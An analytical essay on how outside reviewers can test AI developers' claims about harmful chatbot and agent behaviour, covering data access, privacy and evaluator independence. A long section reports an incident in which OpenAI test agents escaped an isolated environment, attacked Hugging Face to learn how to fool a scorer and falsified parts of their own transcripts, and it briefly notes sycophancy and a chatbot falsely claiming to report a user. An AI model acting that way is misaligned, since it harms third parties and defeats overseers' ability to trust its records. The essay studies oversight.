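A company can publish every problem its executives know about and still leave out most of those its staff noticed. An engineer sees a strange alert, decides the monitor is faulty and closes the case. Her manager passes on only the problems that seem important, and so does his own manager. If four people in turn each pass on 80% of the real problems they see, only 41% reach the public report.

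### "We fixed it"

The developer can show that the count fell after it changed the model, but counts also fall without any change to the model. Suppose the developer tracks 20 kinds of fault, each of which appears about 50 times a week in its sample. By chance alone, at least one of them will reach 65 or more in roughly a third of weeks. The team notices the jump and changes the model, and the next week the count is back to about 50. The fall of almost a quarter looks like a success even if the change did nothing.

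A real fall in the measured rate can also be misleading. The model may have learned to avoid only what the grader detects, which was also a concern with GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores. A new privacy setting may also have removed the riskiest conversations from the analysed traffic.

### Records that would test each claim

| Claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| We looked at the relevant traffic | Counts of all conversations by product and by reason for exclusion, and classifier totals for traffic the developer doesn't store |
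| We defined the harm sensibly | Every dated version of the definition, and a random sample of conversations to which she can apply her own |
| Our graders are accurate | The grader and its instructions, plus flagged and unflagged conversations for her own experts to label |
| We reported what we found | The log of alerts, including those that staff closed and why, and the summaries that managers received |
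| We fixed it | Samples from before and after the change, one grader to run on both, and a list of everything else that changed at the time |

Some of these records don't exist. If a clinic's contract forbids the developer to keep conversations, an outside reviewer can't read them either, and can at most find out how much traffic isn't kept.

### The argument from incentives

Unlike the invented developer, real developers want a low number, because a high one can drive away customers and strengthen lawsuits like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. These developers also decide how hard to look, when to stop and what to publish.

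Checking a surprising result is good practice, but a team that checks only unwelcome results can bias its figures even if nobody cheats. Suppose the true rate of a harm is 0.05%, and each measurement is equally likely to come out at 0.04% or 0.06%. If the team gets 0.04%, it publishes. If it gets 0.06%, it suspects a fault in the grader, measures again and publishes the second result. It will publish 0.04% three times out of four, and its published figures will average 0.045%.

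There are good replies to this argument. Developers see far more data than any outsider, and see it sooner. They also have their own reasons to find faults, since users leave a product that keeps failing and a fault usually costs more to fix later. Several of the best-documented failures are known in detail because developers described them. Anthropic published the share of requests that its 2025 bugs affected, and OpenAI's researchers corrected two mistakes in their forecasting study even though both corrections made their method look worse. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders have motives too, since an academic will probably get more attention for reporting an alarming rate than a dull one.

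It would be wrong to dismiss a developer's figures just because they come from the developer, but developers have much stronger reasons to find some faults than others. Programmers complain when Claude breaks their code, and some of them switch to a competitor. But users gave the flattering version of GPT-4o good ratings. Someone who gets bad advice about a medicine may never connect it with an illness a month later, and the target of a stalker who uses a chatbot may not be a customer at all. A company can do well commercially for a long time without discovering faults like these.

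The record of voluntary disclosure also overstates how open developers are, because it leaves out the failures they didn't disclose. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic explained its bugs, and OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki but chose not to say so. A developer's admission of a fault is therefore stronger evidence than its assurance that there is none.

### The Hugging Face incident

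The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusually good test of these arguments because insiders and outsiders examined the same events. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Because this happened in internal tests and not in customer traffic, OpenAI could show outsiders the records without exposing users' private chats. An inquiry into users' conversations would be harder to arrange.

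Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, and OpenAI (2026) made this public a day later.

OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on August 26. The second is a joint report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

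OpenAI's report describes a warning that got lost inside the company. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym and to agents using such a board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were still not aware of the message board or its significance. If asked that week what the company had found, those leaders could have given an honest but badly incomplete answer.

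OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. That counts in favour of internal investigation, since the most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's monitoring come from OpenAI. But METR had no mandate to examine how OpenAI handled the alerts, so readers can't confirm from its report that OpenAI listed all of them.

### Which records the outsiders received

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They started the first visit, at the end of July, with about 80 transcripts (full records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a much fuller copy of the board with 1.2 million entries.

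OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a sensible way to find important ones quickly. To see how much the search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

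OpenAI had at first preferred to use the existing files because assembling the rest would take much longer, and METR had agreed on condition that it could describe the gaps. After the second visit, OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited the investigators back. This time it ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the main message board, and found 1,196. The investigators drew another 100 messages and matched 93 to the exact action behind them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their files had written well over 95% of the messages, though with a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

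They learned from the fuller set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent.

In this case, "we looked at the relevant traffic" would have been wrong by a factor of about three, even though OpenAI was cooperating and wanted an answer. The investigators noticed because they could compare the transcripts with a second set of records, the message board. Someone examining a chatbot could run a similar check by randomly sampling conversations from a log of all requests and counting how many appear in the developer's dataset.

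### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded several subjects:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
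- the extent of the security damage
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good

The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They saw only one transcript from between June 26 and July 6, and they relied on OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing. Their count covers only agents that used the main message board, so it could miss an agent that joined the attack without posting there.

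The amount of text caused a different problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that its behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no specific case of lying but couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. An early scan for deception also missed the falsified records. The investigators found them only when they followed up and then scanned specifically for falsification. Outsiders can clearly have the same trouble with definitions and graders as a developer does, but the difference here is that METR described it at length.

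### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Which events does the report cover? | The earlier misbehaviour in spring, the attack, and agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems up to July 19 | June 26 to July 13, and almost entirely from July 7 |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their test problems | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it |
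| Did agents falsify records of their actions? | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries; no sign that agents changed earlier entries |
| Would the new safeguards have helped? | The current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Outside the agreed scope |

The disagreement about motive is partly one of emphasis. The investigators' AI agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's explanation has some support, but it leaves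 out the scorer, which was probably the more common motive.

The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents want the answers, a developer can hide the answers better. According to METR, these agents had worked out how to produce valid answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face because they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, the scorer would not have checked this. Hiding the answers would not have removed their reason for the attack.

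The two statements about falsified records may both be true. OpenAI could be referring to logs other than the transcripts METR read, or to changes in agents' existing entries. Readers can't tell which, and METR couldn't respond because it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Comparing one falsified transcript with the matching log would probably settle the question.

The outside report also added that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) called this much larger than previously believed. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, but METR at least described the instructions, which told agents to solve each problem only in the intended way.

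METR and Redwood have not tested OpenAI's claims about its fixes. OpenAI reports, for instance, that its agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they run with ChatGPT's production setup. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI lists it among the experts retained to assist its lawyers, which is a different job from reviewing the company for the public.

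Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and published a detailed account with code and evidence in July. Those records helped OpenAI recognise its agents' work, and they are consistent with METR's finding that the agents lost access on July 13. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, there is usually no second company with its own logs.

### Who chooses, pays and approves

METR and Redwood reached their own conclusions, some of which contradict OpenAI's. But OpenAI had chosen the two organizations and selected the data, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had over 100. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them say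 so, and they wrote that it had not. The copy on Redwood Research's site, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with the same statement.

OpenAI's standard terms give it control over what outsiders who test its models before release can publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors publish after "confidentiality and accuracy review". The contract excerpts at the end of that post are stricter than this phrase suggests. They require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential.

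A developer's review for accuracy can improve a report, because the developer may know that a log uses the wrong time zone or that a test ran on an old version. A right of approval also lets the company block a finding that is accurate but embarrassing. OpenAI names three reports, by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, that it reviewed before the assessors published them. Outsiders can't know whether there were others it didn't approve. A fairer contract would give the developer a fixed number of days to comment and let it remove only certain things, such as users' identities and unpatched security flaws. It would also let the reviewer object publicly to cuts.

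Payment is probably a smaller problem than it seems. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free model access to review the transcripts. But even unpaid reviewers want the company to invite them back. METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers disclose this pressure, but anyone who needs a company's permission to do the next review is under it.

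A developer also influences the result of a review by choosing the question. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI had outsiders review its tests of whether criminals could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. Under its guidelines, OpenAI would accept only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought OpenAI needed three more months of tests would have had to say so outside the review. OpenAI did publish which recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

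Evaluators often have little time, even for broad questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that short deadlines and limited access make evaluators more likely to miss dangerous abilities, because evaluators can't adapt or repeat their tests. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI were enough to correct the first, partial picture, but some of the automated analysis went unread.

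### Testing a model is not examining its use

Even a reviewer with generous terms can answer only the questions her records cover. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside assessment: laboratories run their own tests on a model, experts try it on tasks from their field, or reviewers assess OpenAI's methods. None of these shows how people use the model.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators who test dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. At the highest, they can inspect the model's internal workings, retrain it and read comprehensive information about it. Even with the highest level of access, they wouldn't learn how often people who ask about ibuprofen don't mention that they have kidney disease.

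The Hugging Face investigators examined records of what agents had done, but those agents were working on OpenAI's test problems. Neither the investigators nor a laboratory with a month to test the medicine chatbot could have discovered that its true failure rate was 0.046%. Evaluators embedded in a company couldn't have discovered it either if they saw only models and test results. To find that rate, an outsider needs real conversations or counts drawn from them, including some from the 40% that the developer left out.

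## Ways to give outside reviewers access to interaction data

Outsiders can study real conversations in five ways. They can use public datasets, ask users to donate their chats, have the developer run queries on its data and return only totals, read records at the developer's offices, or get a court or regulator to order the developer to hand records over. In late 2026, most of the attention went to the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI had brought into their offices, but the terms published so far don't clearly let any of those evaluators sample users' conversations.

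### Public chats

WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed that researchers could publish their de-identified chats. Anyone can take these conversations, have a newer model write the next answer in each, and count the faults. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses the same method with private data.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this on five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Each model wrote a new final answer in about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 19 kinds of fault: 11 kinds of disallowed content and eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. The team then compared the results with failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic, which OpenAI had estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations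 per model.

For 95% of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the predicted rate. If the prediction from WildChat is 10 cases in 100,000 answers, the real rate will usually be between about 1 and 110 in 100,000. That range is wide, but the rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, so WildChat can still separate common faults from rare ones. The errors were 1.86 times as large as when OpenAI simulated each model on its own real conversations.

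WildChat also provides some information about which model is worse. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the conversations predate the fault by years. In a version of the test with three models, Williams and colleagues found that using WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

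Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model states something as true despite expressing doubt in its reasoning. The three-model version gave smaller errors, a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without.

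WildChat was far less accurate on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other categories. WildChat contains very little of this kind of use, so it is no guide to how often an agent makes mistakes such as deleting the wrong file. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were a single greeting. The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6, because these six make up most of the eight categories of misaligned behaviour. The two averages probably use different calculations, and a few very large errors may have raised the 37.

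Only OpenAI could do this validation, because only OpenAI has the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with the same safety systems as ChatGPT, which an outsider working through the API may not have. The error may be different for Claude or Gemini. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues say the dataset may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies'.

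To test the method on other companies' models, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging difficult conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is encouraging, though both methods may mostly be detecting ordinary faults such as overconfidence. The judge may also favour models from its own company. Replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out such a bias.

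Reviewers can't use WildChat to settle the dispute over the medicine chatbot in the previous section. The developer claimed that 0.01% of conversations contained dangerous advice, and the true figure was 0.046%. With an error factor of 11, a WildChat result of 0.01% would be consistent with both. Reviewers could use it to expose a much larger error, such as a claim of one case in 100,000 when they find 300 in 100,000. A pharmacist can also test the developer's definition of dangerous advice by putting WildChat's medicine questions to the model, counting the dangerous answers by her own standard, and checking how many the developer's definition would leave out.

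Using public datasets intrudes least on users' privacy, and reviewers can publish whatever they find. Some privacy risk remains, because users can't consent on behalf of other people they describe, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have downloaded it. Developers could make these datasets more useful by checking newer ones against their private data, as Sheahan and Carroll urge, and publishing the error for each category.

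### Donated conversations

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their chat history, which they can then give to a researcher. Old conversations donated this way may be more typical of how people talk to a chatbot than those in WildChat, whose users knew from the start that researchers might publish what they typed.

The researcher can also ask her what happened next, such as whether she took the medicine the chatbot recommended.

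Donated chat histories have exposed specific failures, and one transcript is enough to disprove a claim that a model never does something. For about three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian, in his belief that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got the full transcript from Brooks and found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI, which it had no means of doing.

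Donated histories are a poor basis for estimating how many users have had a harmful conversation. Suppose 1% of users have had one. If 5% of those users donate their histories, perhaps because they are angry, and 1% of everyone else does, then 4.8% of the donated histories will contain a harmful conversation. If harmed users are ashamed and only 0.2% of them donate, that share falls to 0.2%. The same true rate can therefore look 24 times higher in one study than in another. Adjusting for age or country doesn't correct this, because the decision to donate depends on the harm itself.

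Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a random panel first and asking everyone on it, so that they at least know how many refused. If 60% agree and 1% of those have had a harmful conversation, the rate for the whole panel is at least 0.6%, but it could be as high as 40.6% if everyone who refused had had one too. The histories also omit temporary chats and anything the user deleted.

The donor can read the file and remove anything she wants before sending it, so she loses little privacy, though the same isn't true of the people she mentions. The developer has no say over publication.

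### Questions run inside the developer's systems

A reviewer who can't read the conversations may still be able to get counts of what they contain. She defines what to count, writes the grader's instructions, and specifies which conversations to sample. The developer then runs the grader on its own servers and gives her the totals. The three outside groups that used Anthropic Insights in 2026 worked roughly this way, though they were studying how people use Claude, not auditing Anthropic's safety figures.

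This is the least intrusive way to test a published rate. The reviewer can apply her own definition to real traffic, run one grader on samples from before and after a fix, and ask how many conversations the developer excluded and why. She can't see where the grader went wrong, a problem Anthropic's outside groups also had. She could have someone with permission to read chats label a few hundred of them, but that person would normally work for the developer.

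Totals can also give people away. If 412 users in a small town had asked about HIV treatment by Tuesday and 413 had by Wednesday, anyone who knows that one particular man started using the chatbot on Wednesday has learned something about him. Refusing to release small totals doesn't help, because both totals are large. Differential privacy does help, because it adds random noise to each total. The typical size of the noise is:

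noise ≈ 1.4 × *k* / *ε*

Here *k* is the most that one person can add to the total, and *ε* sets the strength of the protection; lower values protect people better. If each user counts once and *ε* is 1, the noise is about 1.4. A count of 50 harmful cases in a random sample already varies by about 7 from chance, so the reviewer loses almost no accuracy. But if she counts conversations and one user can contribute 20 of them, the noise is about 28, more than half of the count. She should therefore count users, or cap the number of conversations per user. Each question weakens the protection, so she also needs a limit on how many she can ask.

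The reviewer still has to trust that the developer ran her grader on all the traffic it said it did. She can test this by planting conversations. Suppose she opens 200 accounts with the same mix of settings as real users, mentions a village that doesn't exist in one conversation on each, and later asks how many conversations mention it. If the answer is 120, the promised sample covers about 60% of such traffic, give or take 7 percentage points. The developer must not know which accounts are hers, and its contract with her has to allow the test.

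Conversations that the developer doesn't keep are harder to count. A grader would have to process them as they pass through the developer's systems, or run on the customer's own servers. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does something close to this, though OpenAI decides what it looks for. A reviewer could use a similar system to answer a question about clinics with zero-retention contracts, whose past conversations neither she nor OpenAI's staff could read.

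Secure enclaves can provide stronger technical guarantees. They are isolated parts of a computer that run an agreed program without letting either side see the other's data. Charnock and colleagues discuss using them to test models, and note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time and that such tools need to become more efficient on very large computations.

The developer can block publication by not releasing a total. A contract should therefore let the developer withhold a result only when it could identify someone, and let the reviewer publish any question the developer doesn't answer.

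### Reviewers inside the company

Some questions require a person to read the records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. That month, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs.

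Anthropic was the first to give outside reviewers employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that the team's six members have company computers, offices and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

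According to that story, customer data are also off limits, along with legally privileged information and the design of the models. But a second Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data among the information Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. If METR can read users' conversations but not quote them, it could check most of what Anthropic says about them. If it can't read them, the most generous access any developer has announced doesn't include production traffic.

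METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published on November 5, was on a different subject. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

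OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, tools and risk assessments | Reuters' two accounts differ |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer in training, tests or use inside OpenAI | Only use inside OpenAI is mentioned |
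| METR at OpenAI | Training and test records, and monitoring records, from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not mentioned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, and transcripts from training and test runs | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not mentioned |

The OpenAI reviewers may come across users' words, because OpenAI trains on some chats and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists training data among the things the reviewers can see. But training data aren't a random sample of traffic, so reviewers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Apollo's project comes closest to an audit of real use. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and will test, among other claims, the claim that models haven't attempted subversion when OpenAI's own staff use them.

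Altman pledged "employee-like access", but these terms fall well short of it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The six-week pilot starts in early December, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that reviewers can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

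Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also agreed to a narrower alignment assessment than METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the point comes from a footnote in OpenAI's own announcement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the groups were credible and their work valuable, but that OpenAI had still not kept Altman's promise.

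The publication terms are better than those in OpenAI's standard contracts for outside testers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. More worryingly, Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that her manager closed an alert without reading it, and no record exists, Apollo may only be able to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

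Transluce accepts computing power and equipment from OpenAI for its pilot, but no payment, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. A firm that earns far more from selling Claude to its clients than from reviewing it has an incentive to review it leniently.

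If a developer let an embedded reviewer read users' conversations, her own experts could check the accuracy of the developer's graders, which they can't do from totals alone. She could also compare the alert log with what the developer reported. But she would be reading some of the most private things people write, without their knowledge.

### Access by court order or law

The largest known transfer of chatbot conversations to outsiders came from a copyright lawsuit, not a safety review. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% had no connection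 to the case.

The order does give outsiders access to interaction data. A sample of that size would also be ample for safety research, since even a fault in 0.01% of conversations would appear about 2,000 times. But the publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and a protective order limits who can see the conversations and what they can do with them. A court can force a developer to open its records, but what people look for in them depends on the dispute. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, similarly, the records concern one user. They may show whether OpenAI handled her account properly, but not how it handles the thousands of other accounts it flags.

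Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what a safety researcher needs. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to children or to public health. They have to be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data safe, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it doesn't get to approve the findings.

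The act has no category for chatbots, so Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if it counts as part of a designated service. Grok runs inside X, which the Commission has designated, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the act into Grok's role there. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025 by OpenAI's count, far above the threshold for designation. Even with ChatGPT search designated, OpenAI could argue that conversations without a web search, which are likely to include those about suicide, aren't part of a search engine.

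Audit laws mostly address matters other than access to interaction data. Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor can judge that largely from written policies, test results and records of decisions, so the law covers interaction data indirectly at most. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Both bills would affect who audits a developer and how far to trust those auditors, but neither, as introduced, gave auditors the right to sample conversations.

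A law could require large developers to run a qualified reviewer's questions on a random sample of their traffic and release the totals, so reviewers wouldn't need the raw chats. A regulator could decide any disputes over privacy.

### The privacy objection

Developers say they can't share conversations because the conversations are private. The privacy concern is real, though it also suits developers, and removing names doesn't resolve it. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one of the users, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Chats are more revealing than searches. A user who mentions her rare disease, her job at the local school and her son's age has probably identified herself to anyone in her town, even if software has removed every name.

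The privacy risk to a user depends on how the reviewer selects conversations. If a service has 900 million weekly users who each have five conversations a week, and a reviewer reads 2,000 of that week's conversations at random, the chance that she reads one of a particular user's is about 1 in 450,000. But if she reads one conversation from each of 2,000 users among the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning, the chance for each person in that group is about 1 in 675. Safety reviews expose the people with the most to lose, which is a strong reason to answer as many questions as possible with totals and to read only as many conversations as it takes to check the grader.

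Consent is difficult because most users have accepted terms that let the developer's staff and contractors read some chats, but may not have expected a university researcher to read them. Asking each user for permission respects this, but the resulting sample would have the same bias as donated conversations. A reasonable compromise is to tell users plainly about outside review and let them opt out. In the medicine example, 40% of traffic was missing and the true rate was 4.6 times the published one. If only 10% were missing, and dangerous advice were again ten times as common in the missing traffic, the true rate would be 1.9 times the published one. The reviewer should publish the share of users who opted out so that readers can do this calculation.

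Businesses have a separate objection about confidentiality. A law firm that pastes a client's contract into a chatbot may have promised the client that nobody else will see it, and a developer that showed such chats to reviewers could break its own agreement with the firm. Reviewers should leave this traffic out unless the customer agrees, or run the fault count on the customer's own servers, and state how much they left out. Reviewers who work with several developers could also carry one company's methods to another, even by accident.

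Other industries routinely let outsiders examine sensitive records. Charnock and colleagues list the precautions these industries use, including review rooms on the company's premises, background checks, accounts that expire automatically, access only to the records a task requires, and a log of everything the reviewer opens. They propose these precautions for people who test models, but the same ones would work just as well for people who review conversations. A reviewer could read conversations on a computer with no internet connection, in a room where phones are banned, after software had removed names and another person had checked the result. Her confidentiality agreement should cover what she learns about users but leave her free to disclose her conclusions about the developer.

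These precautions require money and staff time, and they don't eliminate the risk. But the developer's contractors already read users' chats, so a developer that considers its precautions good enough for them can't easily argue that no precautions would be good enough for a few independent reviewers. The privacy objection also doesn't apply to releasing a total with enough random noise added to protect individual users.

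### The least intrusive route for each claim

| Claim | Least intrusive route that can test it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The new model gives far fewer bad answers in ordinary chats" | Public chats | Both models, and a grader that neither developer nor model has trained against |
| "Our model never does this" | Donated conversations | One authentic transcript that shows it doing so |
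| "We defined the harm sensibly" | Public chats to find gaps; questions run inside to see how much the gaps matter | The developer's exact definition |
| "We looked at the relevant traffic" | Questions run inside | Counts by product and reason for exclusion, plus planted conversations |
| "This happens in 0.01% of conversations" | Questions run inside | Her own definition and a random sample, with the grader's errors measured |
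| "The fix halved the rate" | Questions run inside | One grader, and samples from before and after the fix |
| "Our graders are accurate" | Reading on site | Flagged and unflagged conversations for her own experts to label |
| "Our agents behave when staff use them" | Reading on site | Action logs and monitoring alerts from inside the company, but no customers' chats |
| "We reported what we found" | Reading on site | The alert log, including closed cases, but few full conversations |
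| "We handled this user's case properly" | A court's or regulator's order, if the company won't share the file | One account's conversations and the record of who decided what |
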